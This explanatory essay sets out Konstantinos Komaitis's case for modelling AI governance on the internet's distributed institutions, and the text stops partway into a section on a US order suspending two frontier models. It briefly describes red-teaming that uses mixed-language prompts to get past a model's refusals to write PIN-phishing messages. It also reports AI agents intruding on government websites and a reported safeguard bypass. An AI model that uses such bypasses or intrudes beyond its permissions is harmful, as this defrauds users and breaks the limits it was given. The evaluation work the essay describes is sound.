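# Konstantinos Komaitis on what internet governance can teach AI governance

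## Who is Konstantinos Komaitis, and how is the internet governed?

Konstantinos Komaitis is an internet policy analyst who works from Geneva for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He argues that AI governance should learn from the internet, which became a global network without any single authority over it. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) describes how several organisations each took on one job and how common standards connected their work. "None of these organizations runs the Internet," he writes. He has spent most of his career in or around those organisations, starting as a critic of one of them.

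### A lawyer's quarrel with ICANN

Komaitis taught internet policy for seven years at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, where he also earned his doctorate in law. His thesis became the 2010 book *The Current State of Domain Name Regulation*, whose subtitle calls domain names "second class citizens" in a world that trademarks dominate.

A domain name is the readable address of a website, such as example.com. A trademark is a word or sign that the law reserves for one trader, usually only for certain goods and in certain countries, so many firms can own the same word at once. But only one party can hold a given name under .com, whatever their trade or country. In 1999 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names, adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) to handle the resulting disputes.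 Anyone who registers a .com name accepts the policy as part of the contract. A trademark owner can then take a complaint to an approved arbitration body, and must show that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. If the panel agrees, it can cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant.

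Komaitis objected to almost all of this. In *New Book on Domain Name Regulation*, a summary he posted on the industry site CircleID, he wrote that the policy was meant for a very small fraction of trademark infringements but had grown to cover nearly every trademark dispute online. He thought the panels were ignoring the limits of ordinary trademark law, such as national borders and free speech. He wanted the law to recognise domain names as a distinct kind of right, so that their holders would have some property to defend.

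Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a long-standing participant in these disputes, called the argument original and fundamentally important in his review, the Internet Governance Project's *Domain Names as Second Class Citizens* (2010). He singled out the lopsided procedure, which holds the registrant to fixed rules but gives the complainant more choices. Ken Ryan, a reader of Komaitis's CircleID post, thought the subtitle had things backwards. He wrote that more than 100 US trademarks include the name Ryan and nine consist only of that name, yet only one owner can have ryan.com. His point about scarcity is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint about procedure.

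The UDRP also raised a question about who writes the rules, because ICANN used contracts to bind registrants worldwide to a policy that no parliament had passed. Komaitis blamed the policy's contents on lobbying by trademark owners. The book's opening chapter is titled "Taking on the Sins of ICANN and the UDRP", according to the publisher's page. Komaitis also took part in ICANN's rule-making. He chaired its Non-Commercial Users Constituency and sat on the team that drafted trademark protections for new domain endings, according to an undated biography from WAN-IFRA, the news publishers' association.

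He then spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, a non-profit that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, helped to found. His work there, which included the handover of American oversight described below, gave him first-hand knowledge of the internet's institutions. The Society was also one of their main advocates. Later he worked on data governance at The New York Times and became a fellow of the Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels. *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023) first set out his case about AI in November 2023. By then he was also a non-resident fellow at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which now lists him as a resident senior fellow who leads the Atlantic Council's work on global digital governance.

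### What happens when someone opens a web page

When a reader in Nairobi opens an American newspaper's site at a .com address, the reader's computer must first find the site's IP address, the number that networks use to deliver data. It sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that the reader's internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries one of the root servers. These hold the internet's topmost directory, a list of every ending such as .com, .org or .ke and the servers responsible for each. ICANN maintains that list. The root server refers the resolver to the .com servers, which the company Verisign runs under a contract with ICANN. Those servers refer it to the newspaper's own servers, which supply the address.

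ICANN hands out large blocks of numbers to five Regional Internet Registries, non-profits that each serve one part of the world. ARIN, the North American registry, would typically have passed a smaller block, including that address, to the company that hosts the newspaper's site. AFRINIC, the African registry, would typically have passed a block to the reader's provider in Nairobi. The registries keep the records that stop two networks from claiming the same numbers.

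The data then crosses several networks with different owners, on machines from different manufacturers. It arrives because all of them follow the same published rules for addressing data, choosing routes and requesting pages. Engineers call this interoperability, the ability of separately built or run systems to work together through common standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the standards in this example. Its motto is "rough consensus and running code", which means that a proposal needs broad agreement among the engineers and software that works. Nobody has to adopt the standards, but Komaitis (2026) points out in *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* that systems that ignored the protocols failed to connect with the rest.

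Each body's power is narrow. If the newspaper prints something false, ICANN cannot remove the article, because its bylaws prohibit it from regulating content. ARIN does not control names, and the IETF does not decide who gets an address. A court or a government can still act against the newspaper, its hosting company or Verisign if it has jurisdiction over them, so the internet has always been subject to law even without a central operator. The division of labour is easy to get wrong. Komaitis wrote several times in his book that ICANN enforces domain-name rulings by changing records at the root, but Mueller pointed out in his review that the change happens one level down, at the registry for .com or whichever ending is involved.

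### Governments against the "internet community"

One government, that of the United States, oversaw part of this system for years. In the 1990s a small group of computer scientists around Jon Postel kept the central lists of names and numbers. Mueller recalled to Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, that these scientists found themselves making policy about markets and trademarks when people began to ask for new endings alongside .com. The Clinton administration did not want national regulators or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, to take over the job. It asked the people who built and used the internet to form a private non-profit, and they created ICANN in 1998. The US Commerce Department kept oversight of the central lists through a contract with ICANN.

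Other governments resented this and took it to the United Nations. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. It also dealt with access to technology in poorer countries, but one of its main disputes was over control of ICANN, which was also a dispute between two ways of making rules.

In multilateral governance, governments make rules with one another, as in most of the United Nations. When the ITU revises a telecommunications treaty, for instance, states negotiate and sign the text. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, and none of them alone is in charge. For example, at NETmundial, a 2014 conference in São Paulo, speakers from governments, business and civil society queued in separate lines, and the lines took turns.

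The case for multilateral governance starts from the equality of states. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), Mueller says governments were shocked to find ICANN, a private Californian non-profit, making global policy under the oversight of only one government, the United States. Other governments had only an advisory role. Open participation also takes time and money. Mueller, who favours non-state governance, concedes that those who can afford to take part are mostly specialists and businesses that make money from the outcome.

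The engineers and activists on the other side thought the internet had worked because governments left it alone. They noticed that China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the states asking for a role. They also feared internet fragmentation, the splitting of one global, interoperable network by technology, law or politics. A country that ran its own root list would divide the network technically, since the same address could then lead to different sites in different places. A law that keeps citizens' data on domestic servers divides it legally, while the cables and protocols stay the same. People sometimes disagree about what counts as fragmentation. The journalist Monika Ermert recalls in *Missing Link*, her review of twenty years of WSIS, that some long-established networkers saw a trend towards it even in domain names in Chinese or Cyrillic script, which others had demanded so that more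 people could use the internet.

The Geneva round did not settle the dispute, and governments asked the UN Secretary-General for a working group to prepare the next one. That next round produced the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Its paragraph 34 contains the definition of internet governance that diplomats still use, in which governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply the shared principles, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape the internet's evolution and use. This definition covers what people do online as well as names and numbers. The phrase about roles matters because paragraph 35 assigns them. Policy authority over public policy issues is "the sovereign right of States", the private sector has an important part in technical and economic development,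 and civil society matters "especially at community level".

Elsewhere the Agenda includes language that diplomats from either camp could quote. Paragraph 29 calls for international management that is "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full involvement of the other groups. Paragraph 37 recommends a "multi-stakeholder approach", as far as possible, at all levels.

Mueller thinks the states got the better of this bargain and that the word "multistakeholder" helped them. He says the founders of ICANN never used it and talked about privatisation instead. The term came from UN summits of the 1990s, and the internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005 because it sounded acceptable to governments. He objects that any organisation can invite many participants and call itself multistakeholder, while the label leaves open the question of who decides and how. Komaitis uses the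 word approvingly, so that question applies to him too.

Tunis also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to all these groups. It makes no binding decisions, which is partly why governments could accept it and also why critics often call it a talking shop. Participants exchange evidence, argue, and take ideas back to the bodies that do have powers. Smaller versions of the forum have followed. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026*, from the registry for Germany's .de addresses, counts 138 national and regional IGFs and 32 standing thematic groups. In December 2025 the UN's twenty-year review of WSIS made the forum permanent.

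### The end of American oversight

The summit left the American contract in place. The contract covered the functions of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the central records from the web-page example: the root list, the large blocks of addresses, and the registers of technical values that IETF standards rely on. The US government had promised in 1998 to withdraw by 2000, but it stayed, partly because few people trusted the young ICANN to run itself. ICANN's early conduct gave them reasons for distrust. After voters elected several of its critics to the board, the other members isolated them, and ICANN later abolished the elections.

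In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand over its role to the "global multi-stakeholder community". The old dispute over wording resurfaced within days. UN officials welcomed the plan as a major step towards the *multilateral* governance that the UN had wanted for years, according to *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014), a UN news item reprinted by Scoop.

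Two years of drafting followed. One group compiled a plan for the IANA functions, and another worked on how to hold ICANN accountable without the US government. Komaitis, then at the Internet Society, was campaigning for the handover. In *The IANA Stewardship Transition* (2015), a post for CircleID, he called it a milestone and urged readers to comment before the September deadline. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz and his allies said that the Obama administration was giving the internet to Russia and China. They failed to stop the handover, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, now performs the functions, and the five regional registries have a service agreement with ICANN for their part of the work. In ICANN's announcement, *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community*, Jett (2016) promised the community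 direct recourse against decisions by the organisation or its board, and told internet users they would notice no difference.

People still disagree about why Washington gave up control when it did. Before the handover, Komaitis told Sana Ali in an interview for a London School of Economics blog that too many people attributed it to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. He preferred to credit a community that had become mature enough for the task. Mueller gives far more weight to Snowden and to an ITU conference in late 2012, where other governments attacked the United States for preaching multistakeholder governance while holding a privilege that no other state had. The 1998 plan explains why the United States aimed to withdraw but does little to explain why it acted in 2014. Mueller's account of the timing is stronger than Komaitis's.

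Ali also asked what would keep ICANN's board honest without government oversight. Komaitis answered that the board could not risk damaging the legitimacy of the multistakeholder model, and pointed to the accountability mechanisms at the IETF and the regional registries. But according to Mueller, ICANN itself had avoided real accountability for years, and it rewrote its bylaws only when the US government made reform a condition of giving up its oversight role. ICANN is still a Californian corporation under American law, and by 2026 Komaitis was describing American sovereignty over the system as "deferred" rather than abolished.

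## What does he want AI governance to take from the internet?

Komaitis's answer has changed since 2023, when he wrote mostly about who should have a say over AI. By the autumn of 2026 he was writing about who has the skill to test it and how to keep track of software that acts for people.

### Three lessons from 2023

Komaitis published his essay in November 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The European Union and China were working on AI laws, Australia and India seemed content with their existing laws, and the UN, the G7 and the OECD each had principles or panels. He thought these efforts could easily conflict, and that internet governance offered three lessons.

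The first lesson is to include many kinds of actor. The questions AI raises are too many and too complicated for states or companies to handle alone, so people who know different parts of a problem have to work on it together. He admits this approach is imperfect but argues that it lets participants correct their errors as they learn more.

Second, he wants AI governance to include the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, from the start. He cites internet governance's partial failure to do this. The UN's World Summit gave poorer countries a way to take part by linking communications technology to development goals. But the internet then developed quickly while economic and political troubles held many of them back, creating a digital divide that internet organisations have spent years trying to close.

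The third is to include civil society in decision-making. Komaitis says campaign groups have reminded states of their human rights obligations and companies of their users' freedoms, and so have balanced states' political aims against companies' commercial interests. He thinks AI needs this even more, because people can use it for warfare and disinformation.

The second lesson raises a problem for the other two. Poorer countries had seats at the World Summit and still fell behind, because taking part did not give them cables or engineers. Komaitis did not conclude in 2023 that a seat was not enough, but his later proposal fits that view. In October 2026 he wanted to keep any single actor from controlling the knowledge needed to govern AI, and wrote that the objective is "not to give every actor an equal seat at the table".

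### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The October essay responds to a statement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the statement in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) initially listed leaders from 20 countries, including Kenya and South Africa, plus the president of the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries, not including the United States or China. By mid-October, Komaitis put the number at more than 30.

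The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

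Komaitis calls the testing, evaluation and reporting essential, but says the new global institution "deserves more thought". Few public bodies can examine a frontier model on their own, and a small number of companies control much of the computing power, money and expertise. Governments therefore risk depending on these companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. A new global body would start with the same shortage, so he wants to build expertise in many places first.

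### From the Morris worm to FIRST

Komaitis takes his precedent from internet security. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. A design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt, and it reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online. Komaitis describes the first response as uncoordinated. Programmers at several universities soon worked out fixes, but some sites had disconnected for safety and could not receive the emails explaining them.

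The US Defense Department's research agency then paid for the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where people could report security problems and get advice. Other networks, industries and countries set up their own response teams, which knew their systems and users, and the center did not become a global authority. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990, gave these teams a way to reach one another. Government, commercial and academic teams still use it to exchange information across borders. FIRST does not command its members, who take part because a flaw in one network can soon hurt thousands of others.

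Komaitis's general lesson from this is to build technical skill close to where problems occur and then connect it. He does not want to recreate CERTs for AI, which he calls a very different and far more concentrated technology.

The story is good evidence that independent teams will share what they know. But the worm turned up on the early responders' own computers, so they could take it apart without asking anyone. Most AI evaluators can't do the same, because most frontier models run on machines their developers control, and outsiders see only what the developer lets them see. Evaluators are in a similar position to the early responders only with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

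### A network of AI institutes

In the proposal, the place of the response teams is taken by AI safety institutes, which are public or independent bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Komaitis wants them to investigate incidents, develop benchmarks and challenge companies' claims. He says not every country needs a laboratory for frontier models, but a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks in language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

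To work together, the institutes would need four things:

- common standards for evaluation, security, data handling and reporting
- trusted ways to share sensitive information
- accreditation, so that an institute can show it is fit to handle frontier systems
- controlled access to the models

An invented example shows how these work together. A Kenyan ministry plans to use an AI model in a public advice service, and an institute in Nairobi tests it first. The model refuses English requests for messages that trick people into revealing their mobile-money PINs. When the testers mix Swahili and English, as many people in Nairobi do, it writes the messages in 41 of 50 attempts.

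The institute fills in a standard report with the model version, the settings, the exact prompts and the number of failures. Without a common format, colleagues elsewhere could not check the complaint. Fraudsters could use the prompts, so the institute sends the report through a restricted channel. An institute in London has the accreditation and access to run the same prompts on the same version, and it gets 39 failures out of 50. It then tries Hindi mixed with English and finds the same weakness, which suggests that the problem is with mixed languages in general.

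The developer receives both sets of results and strengthens the safeguards. The Nairobi institute repeats the test, the failures fall to one in 50, and the ministry goes ahead. Other institutes add mixed-language prompts to their routine tests.

All this depends on the developer cooperating. If the company disputed the finding, the ministry could drop the model and the institutes could publish a warning, but neither institute could force the company to fix the problem. Komaitis leaves rules and accountability requirements to governments. He wants companies to provide access and technical information, researchers to run tests, and civil society to contribute knowledge of rights and real-world harm.

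*Want AI you can trust?*, a July 2026 article from the Atlantic Council, makes a similar case for a "federated network" of institutes. To spread the cost, it suggests that regions could pool expertise, as African countries have begun to do through the Smart Africa AI Council, and that regular surveys could track which countries are able to do which jobs. It also proposes that the institutes cover privacy, cybersecurity and the authenticity of online content as well as model testing. This would address more of the harms people encounter, though an institute with two evaluators might struggle to cover so much.

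### An authority layer for AI agents

An institute can find out what a model is able to do. In September, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) used *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* to take up the separate question of whether a particular piece of software has permission to do it. Rumman Chowdhury is a data scientist who founded Humane Intelligence, an organisation that works on AI evaluation. The two write about AI agents, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with some autonomy on behalf of a person or organisation.

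Suppose a dentist in Lisbon tells her agent to buy a printer for up to €200 by Friday. Her agent hands the search to another company's shopping agent, which contacts a retailer's agent. The retailer's agent offers a printer for €150 if the buyer also takes an ink subscription at €10 a month. The shopping agent accepts, and the retailer's agent sends the bill to a payment service.

If the payment service checks only the card and the login, the order looks fine. Komaitis and Chowdhury want the service to be able to find out which agent is acting, for whom, who authorised it, to do what, for how long and on what conditions. In this case, the order would carry a record that names the dentist, lists the agents in the chain and states that she authorised the purchase of one printer, for up to €200, until Friday. The payment service could then see that she never agreed to a subscription and refuse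 the order.

They also want people to be able to withdraw a permission. If the dentist changed her mind on Thursday, each agent would have to check that her permission still stood before it acted. Withdrawing permission would not reverse a payment that had already gone through, so she would still need a refund policy or consumer law for that.

Engineers have started building parts of such an "authority layer". The Model Context Protocol connects agents to outside tools and data, and its authorisation framework builds on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Agent2Agent, which Google created and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets agents from different vendors find one another and coordinate. At the IETF, the internet's main standards body, engineers have proposed ways to tie an agent's identity to its permissions along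 a whole chain of delegation. Komaitis and Chowdhury want all of these efforts to follow one principle, verifiable human delegation. Otherwise, they fear, the protocols will connect agents smoothly but without a shared model of accountability.

The internet precedent best fits a standard for how AI agents show they have permission to act. A payment service could turn away any agent that cannot show its permission, so companies would have a commercial reason to adopt the standard, just as anyone who wants to connect to the internet has to use its protocols. A developer has no such reason to submit a model for testing, because an untested model runs just as well.

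The scheme's permission records do little, though, against an agent that enters through a security flaw. Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that the risks come mainly from people who give capable systems consequential permissions, and less from machines that develop their own intentions. But according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had intruded on websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

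Even when the record works, it may not settle who pays. It would show that the shopping agent accepted the ink subscription, but the dentist, the shopping company and the retailer could still argue over the bill. Komaitis and Chowdhury concede that settling this is harder than the technical work, especially when people have to negotiate with powerful companies.

### Does concentrated AI need a central body?

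Komaitis argues that distributed governance suits a system that is "too complex and distributed" for one centre. Yet in the same essay he calls AI's technical infrastructure highly concentrated. Taken at face value, that concentration favours a central body. If a handful of companies build the frontier models, one well-staffed inspectorate could visit them all, and thirty institutes would not each have to negotiate access. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several of OpenAI's founders have proposed a similar body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

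Based on his essay, Komaitis could reply that a few companies build the models, but people use them everywhere, in different languages and under different laws. He could add that because those companies already hold so much of the knowledge, it would be unwise to let only one outside body check them. Having several bodies check the models works well for a flaw like the one in Nairobi, but less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators need to catch that danger before release, at the developer's own site, where local knowledge helps them much less.

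Still, the central authority doesn't have to be global. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so a national regulator in each country could oversee them. A world body that neither country joined would have very little to inspect.

Komaitis's title also presents a starker choice, between a network and an overseer, than the leaders did. They asked UN members to explore an institution that builds on existing mechanisms. A network of institutes could help with the institution's standards and verification, but technicians cannot convene governments in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for several institutions with different memberships, since promoting common standards, sharing AI's benefits and deterring its hostile use are different jobs. On that view, there could be both a network and an institution.

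In the Brookings Institution paper *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend a "network of networks" on other grounds. They expect bureaucracy and geopolitical rivalry to slow any central body, whereas overlapping bodies can carry on when one fails. Their main example is the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 adopted in 2023. Another 49 governments supported it, and the OECD oversaw the development of a system for companies to report how they apply it. This shows that a code can spread without a central authority, but it is weaker evidence that companies change what they do, because the code is voluntary.

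Kerry and colleagues are warier of the internet analogy than Komaitis. They think ICANN proves that self-organised governance can last, but they add that AI raises much broader policy questions and needs more involvement from policymakers. They also accept that no wide agreement on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree, and that companies can exploit differences between national rules. (Cameron Kerry worked on ICANN's new governance plan, first as an official and later at a law firm that advised on it. Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which denies that donations influence its findings.)

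### Can voluntary cooperation open a model, or stop one?

On 9 November 2026, a month after Komaitis's essay, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration, published by Government.nl, is close to parts of his plan. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also recognised a role for the existing international network of AI institutes in making results comparable.

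Common standards, the first item on his list, made some progress without a global overseer. There was less progress on model access. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators little access today can keep the promise without giving them more. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training, but the declaration gives no institute or foreign government the right to use those mechanisms.

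Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak to be effective.

The American arrangement is looser still. At the White House on 29 September, company executives signed a commitment they called "morally binding". According to Görgen, it leaves audits to the companies' boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, had argued much the same about voluntary commitments two weeks earlier in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical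 to the Frontier’s Future*.

Security teams without legal powers still have one way to pressure manufacturers, which is to publicize flaws. The CERT Coordination Center normally discloses a software flaw 45 days after someone reports it, whether or not the manufacturer has a fix, so users can protect themselves. Disclosure is riskier with AI, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards may help attackers, while ordinary users can do little except stop using the model.

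Komaitis would probably accept most of this. In 2023 he dismissed the industry's self-regulation as a patchwork of high-level commitments, and he now supports mandatory testing. He expects the network to produce evidence and governments to compel companies to act. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves the power to stop a dangerous model with the few governments that have jurisdiction over its developer. Kenya, for example, can refuse to buy an American company's model but can't make the company switch it off.

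### Who gets heard

Open membership does not give everyone equal influence, because taking part takes time and money, as Mueller conceded. *Transnational Digital Public Infrastructure, Tech Governance, and Industrial Policy* similarly criticises the "inordinate power" that larger technology companies hold in internet standards organisations. The same could easily happen with AI evaluation. Developers could end up writing the tests they have to pass, since they know the models best and can pay people to attend the meetings.

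Internet specialists may also overestimate their own relevance. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, a long-time participant in internet governance admits that people in the field like to impose their experience on AI, and says that those who work on AI never thought about internet governance.

Komaitis's best reply is to shift the focus from giving groups seats at meetings to building their skills. A government or campaign group that can run its own tests can contradict a company with evidence, not just opinion. The Paris Declaration suggests that much remains to be done. Sierra Leone was the only African country among the nine governments that signed it. The text assigns tasks to policymakers, researchers and developers but does not use the words "civil society".

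His own list contains another obstacle. To be accredited, an institute would have to prove that it can keep a frontier model secure, which takes money and trained staff. If the wealthy institutes base those criteria on their own facilities, an institute in Nairobi may find a flaw and still have to ask one in London to confirm it.

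## Do the conditions that made internet governance work exist for AI?

In two essays from 2026, Komaitis gives different reasons why the internet worked without a central authority. In one, he credits its open architecture, which let people join, build and leave without permission. In the other, he credits American restraint, since the United States could have dominated the network but mostly chose not to. Neither condition carries over easily to AI, because the most capable models are closed and in June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of them.

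### What an open network made possible

Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, contrasts AI with the early internet in three ways. The internet was permissionless, because anyone could publish a website without applying to a central authority. AI is "credentialed", because using a leading model generally requires an account with a company that can refuse or close it. The internet was also interoperable, whereas AI is "enclosed", and each developer decides how outsiders may connect to its model. Finally, internet users could leave a service and build another, but AI "deepens dependency" as people arrange their work around it.

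Komaitis argues that openness kept power contestable, not that it guaranteed democracy. Whistleblowers could still publish and campaigners organise after large companies arrived. Those companies built closed platforms on top of the open protocols, and their ranking systems amplified outrage, but the protocols survived underneath as what he calls a "structural escape hatch".

His conclusion about AI follows in four steps:

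1. The internet's open design limited how far anyone could dominate it.
2. Companies captured much of it anyway.
3. The leading AI systems lack that design, and they predict and steer what people do.
4. So the probability that AI will, on balance, enable democracy is "effectively zero".

These premises support "worse than the internet" much better than "effectively zero". They are also in tension. The more completely companies captured an open network, the less its openness can have protected anyone, and the less AI loses by being closed. If courts, competition law and a free press provided much of the protection, they could do the same for AI.

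Komaitis goes on to propose remedies, so he doesn't seem to think the chance is zero either. He is probably describing the chance if nobody intervenes. He wants interoperability, so that people can switch systems or combine models. He wants companies to disclose the objectives and assumptions behind a system, which he thinks is more useful than publishing all its code. He also wants users to be able to audit and modify the systems they rely on, and he wants public money for non-profit and cooperative alternatives.

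Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide which claims to investigate. Under Komaitis's scheme, the office would assess the effects with claimants before using the model. It would have to disclose whether the model aims to reduce overpayments or to get people the money they are owed, since the model would flag different families depending on the goal. A claimant could contest the result before a body with the power to hear the complaint. None of this requires an open model, so the remedies are useful even if the architecture never changes.

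### Models anyone can download

Komaitis mentions open-source and locally run models but calls them "exceptions rather than the norm". That is a fair description of what most people use, but too dismissive of what they could use. By late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, and smaller ones don't need a data centre. In November, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, posted about running one of these smaller models, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop.

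All three contrasts weaken for open-weight models. Someone with the files can run the model without an account, alter it and connect it to other software, and the developer can't take it back. Komaitis thinks the internet's failures at least left alternatives possible, whereas AI "threatens to remove even this residual hope". Open-weight models keep alternatives possible. They also give AI a structure somewhat like the internet's, with an open layer that specialists can build on and closed services where most people spend their time.

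Unlike a protocol, which can serve for decades, an open-weight model soon falls behind. Only an organisation with a great deal of money and computing power can train a competitive successor, so users still depend on a few companies for new models. If Alibaba, which makes Qwen, stopped releasing weights, users would keep the old model, but it would gradually become less competitive. The released weights also don't reveal the training data or the developer's objectives, so they meet only part of Komaitis's demand for transparency. Distribution is becoming more concentrated as well. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) mentions that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has bought Hugging Face, the platform where many developers share open models.

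### Is "AI" even the right thing to govern?

Milton Mueller, who reviewed Komaitis's book, rejects the idea that AI reversed anything. He argues that "AI" is a label for many different machine-learning applications, which are all functions of distributed computing. He divides this "digital ecosystem" into data, computing power, networks and software. He says primitive forms of AI have existed in it since the 1950s, and large-scale machine learning has raised the same policy worries since the internet took off. He compares five proposals to govern AI with his four elements and concludes that the proposals would require control over all four, which amounts to "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead.

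Some of Komaitis's evidence supports Mueller's case. One of Komaitis's main examples of lost agency is TikTok's "For You" feed, a recommendation system that runs over the open internet. If that feed is the problem, the internet's openness didn't prevent it, and rules for recommendation systems would address it more directly than a theory of AI. The same goes for his worry that software is replacing human judgment in hiring, lending, policing and welfare, since each of these areas already has its own law and regulators.

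Mueller's claim about total control fails for closed frontier models, though. In June 2026 the US government cut off worldwide access to two of them with one letter to one company, without needing to control every network or data centre. The claim is much stronger for open-weight models, since a government that wanted to recall one would have to search private machines everywhere. How far anyone can govern AI as such therefore depends a lot on whether the strongest models stay closed. Regulating applications also leaves a gap, because a general-purpose model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous before anyone has chosen an application for it.

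### The power held in reserve

In his February essay, Komaitis turns from the internet's design to who held power over it. Much of the early internet's equipment was in the United States and subject to US law, as were the companies that ran it. The US government seldom used this position to dictate terms. Komaitis borrows from the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever can suspend the normal rules. By that definition, the United States was sovereign over the internet even in years when it didn't intervene.

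Other governments could not rule out that a future US administration would use sanctions, export controls or its jurisdiction over American companies against them, so they began to protect themselves. They passed data localisation laws, which require companies to store certain data inside the country, and invested in national clouds, which are domestic data centres that ministries and firms can use instead of Amazon's or Microsoft's. Komaitis calls this "anticipatory sovereignty", because states are guarding against something a dominant power could do but has not yet done. Each measure looks reasonable on its own, but he thinks that together they produce a network that is "more territorial, more brittle, and more cautious".

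Komaitis attributes much of the internet's fragmentation to democracies rather than dictators. These democracies still want an open network but worry that it won't last.

### Fear of the possible, or experience?

Komaitis's evidence fits this theory less well than he suggests. He says governments localised data after Edward Snowden's disclosures because they had learned how far America could reach, "not because coercion followed". But Snowden disclosed surveillance that was already happening. A government that moves its data after learning that someone may have been reading it is reacting to harm, even if nobody has threatened it. His other example, sanctions that work through cloud companies and platforms, also involves the use of power.

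Domestic control is a better explanation for some countries. Alexander Klimburg, of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, traces the campaign against non-state internet governance to a Russian resolution at the UN in 1998, fifteen years before the Snowden revelations. He says those revelations gave the campaign a "massive boost". In CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents*, he adds that Russia and China wanted a worldwide system for taking down content.

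Money is also a motive, since a politician who wants to subsidise local cloud companies has good reason to talk about American threats. In its January 2026 resolution on technological sovereignty, the European Parliament complained about dependence on foreign providers and also asked for a comprehensive industrial policy, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026).

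The details of a policy help to separate these motives. A law that only requires domestic storage gives little protection from US authorities, who can order American providers to hand over data they hold abroad, but it does make the data easier for local police to obtain. A domestically owned cloud gives more protection from American orders, so it is better evidence of hedging, though it also benefits local industry. Anticipatory sovereignty probably explains a fair amount of European cloud policy, but it explains much less about Russia or China.

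### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Komaitis listed export controls on AI models among the tools that Washington could use, and Washington used them less than four months later. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called this unprecedented.

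Anthropic could not check nationality inside shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models for everyone (The Next Web, 2026). Its less powerful models kept working.

The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specifics, but officials seemed to have learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

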